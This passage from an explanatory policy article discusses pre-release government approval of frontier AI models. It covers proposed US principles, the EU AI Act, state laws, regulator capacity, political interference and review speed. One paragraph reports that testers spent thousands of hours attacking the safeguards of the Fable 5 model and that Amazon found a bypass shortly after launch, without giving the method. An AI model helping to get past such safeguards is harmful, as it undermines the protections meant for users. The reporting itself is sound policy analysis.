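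Amodei's November principles would cover more than release. Mynavi News reports that developers would also have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, and that the authorities could stop either. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days. The principles address METR's concern about unreleased models.

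None of these plans would make companies publish their training data or algorithms. Anthropic would let developers redact trade secrets from public reports if they describe the kind of material removed, and would forbid evaluators from revealing a model's architecture or size. The 2026 plans thus develop the original proposal's safety requirement but largely drop its disclosure requirement, except where evaluators need the information.

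It is uncertain whether Congress will adopt any of them. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they may get a cool response from the White House. Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei's answer is to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that US companies keep their lead and can be more careful. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from that policy.

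### Europe and the US states

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a veto, but companies do not need the European Commission's consent before a launch, either for the model or for its training-data summary. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold for these duties is 10²⁵ operations in training, unless the provider can show that the model does not pose such risks. Providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches this threshold.

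Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. A provider that launches early therefore risks losing the European market later, which may encourage caution without requiring approval before release.

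This approach suits hosted models much better than open weights, which a provider cannot recall even if the Commission orders it to.

US states also rely mainly on disclosure and penalties:

- **California.** SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
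- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 will add independent audits in 2028. The audits examine compliance and do not decide whether each model can go on sale.

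These laws produce evidence that an approval body could use, and a federal rule could build on them. Anthropic wants states to keep their powers unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed. If states kept those powers, developers would have several sets of rules to follow, although much of the paperwork would overlap.

### Can the government test the models?

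A regulator that cannot judge the evidence must either approve models it does not understand or make companies wait while it catches up. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too little to assess models systematically, and wants at least $100 million a year. The conservative America First Policy Institute has called for the same amount. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

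Staff shortages would matter most when several companies launched at once. Suppose one team takes 30 days to review a model and four models arrive together. If the team reviews them one at a time, the last company waits 120 days for a 30-day review. Four teams would remove the queue without weakening the standard, as the FDA did when it used drug companies' fees to hire more reviewers.

A legal deadline does not solve this problem by itself, because the law must also specify what happens when the deadline passes. If the company may then release its model, an overworked agency approves models by doing nothing. If the company must keep waiting, the shortage blocks new releases. A reasonable compromise might let the agency extend the review once, for a published reason, and only for the functions or users it has concerns about.

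Anthropic has offered to lend the government staff and computing power for its tests. Its help would come quickly, but the government would then depend on a company it is supposed to judge. Fees paid by every large developer into a common fund would provide the same resources with less risk of favouritism. Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding for independent evaluators for a similar reason.

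### Political interference

The June directive followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration over how the military could use the company's models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already designated the company a national security risk. Sexton asks whether officials would have reacted the same way to a report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he says has similar capabilities.

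This comparison is weaker than it looks. The source he cites compares the two models' programming ability, and an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. When OpenAI had a model that officials considered comparable, the government restricted it too. These events do not prove favouritism, but the government could not rule it out without a published standard. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime" and said that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House.

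Even an honest reviewer may have conflicting interests. According to the Center for AI Safety, the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to carry out cyberattacks. Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models the government should see early. An agency that benefits from having a powerful hacking tool before anyone else may be slow to agree that others should have it.

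Private auditors could make reviews less dependent on the White House. But AI companies would pay them, and an auditor that refuses too many models may lose customers. Anthropic proposes rating evaluators and, at least in high-stakes cases, randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers, which would make it harder for developers to choose a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would still let the Secretary of Commerce, whose department suspended Fable 5, issue emergency orders. A right to challenge an order quickly in court would probably protect companies better than private auditors alone.

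Officials also need a way to handle reports from companies with a stake in the result. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but it also runs its own AI business, and at least five other companies called officials about Fable 5. A competitor's report may be accurate, but the regulator should have an independent evaluator reproduce the finding before acting, unless the danger is too urgent to wait a few days.

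### Large firms and small ones

Approval rules tend to favour companies that can afford to comply. A large developer can assign a department to the paperwork and earn money from its existing products during a review, while a start-up with one model may run out of money. Carpenter and Ezell add that a market with few companies is easier to regulate, so a regulator may be too willing to accept such a market.

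Anthropic's spending and revenue thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups. They would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model, a case that becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. Anthropic accepts in its framework that rules may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. A start-up below the financial limits would then need a review only if its model had a specified dangerous ability, and the government could pay for that review.

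Approval requirements are harder to apply to foreign developers. The United States could bar a Chinese company from selling an unapproved model domestically, but it could not easily stop people from downloading weights published abroad. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter much more for AI than for medicines. Without such rules, a long American review gives customers a reason to switch, as some did when Fable 5 became unavailable.

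### Speed, and what approval can miss

Sexton worries that a government agency could take years to decide on products that companies replace every few months. A 30-day review is much less of a burden, particularly if it runs alongside the developer's own tests. If a model leads the market for six months, a separate 30-day review takes up about a sixth of that time. If 20 days of the review overlap with existing preparation, it adds only 10 days, or about an eighteenth.

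A short review can miss a weakness that users find almost immediately. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Two days after the launch, Amazon reported a way to bypass them. Another month of the same tests might have revealed it, but that isn't guaranteed, because customers have different ideas from testers.

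An approval body also needs the power to act after release, as medicines regulators do when they change a warning or withdraw a drug. It could have responded to Amazon's report by blocking only the disputed cyber functions of Fable 5 while an evaluator checked them. Forrest warns that action after release will not always work, particularly with open-source models. The case for requiring approval is strongest for those models, because the decision before publication is the regulator's only real chance to prevent access.
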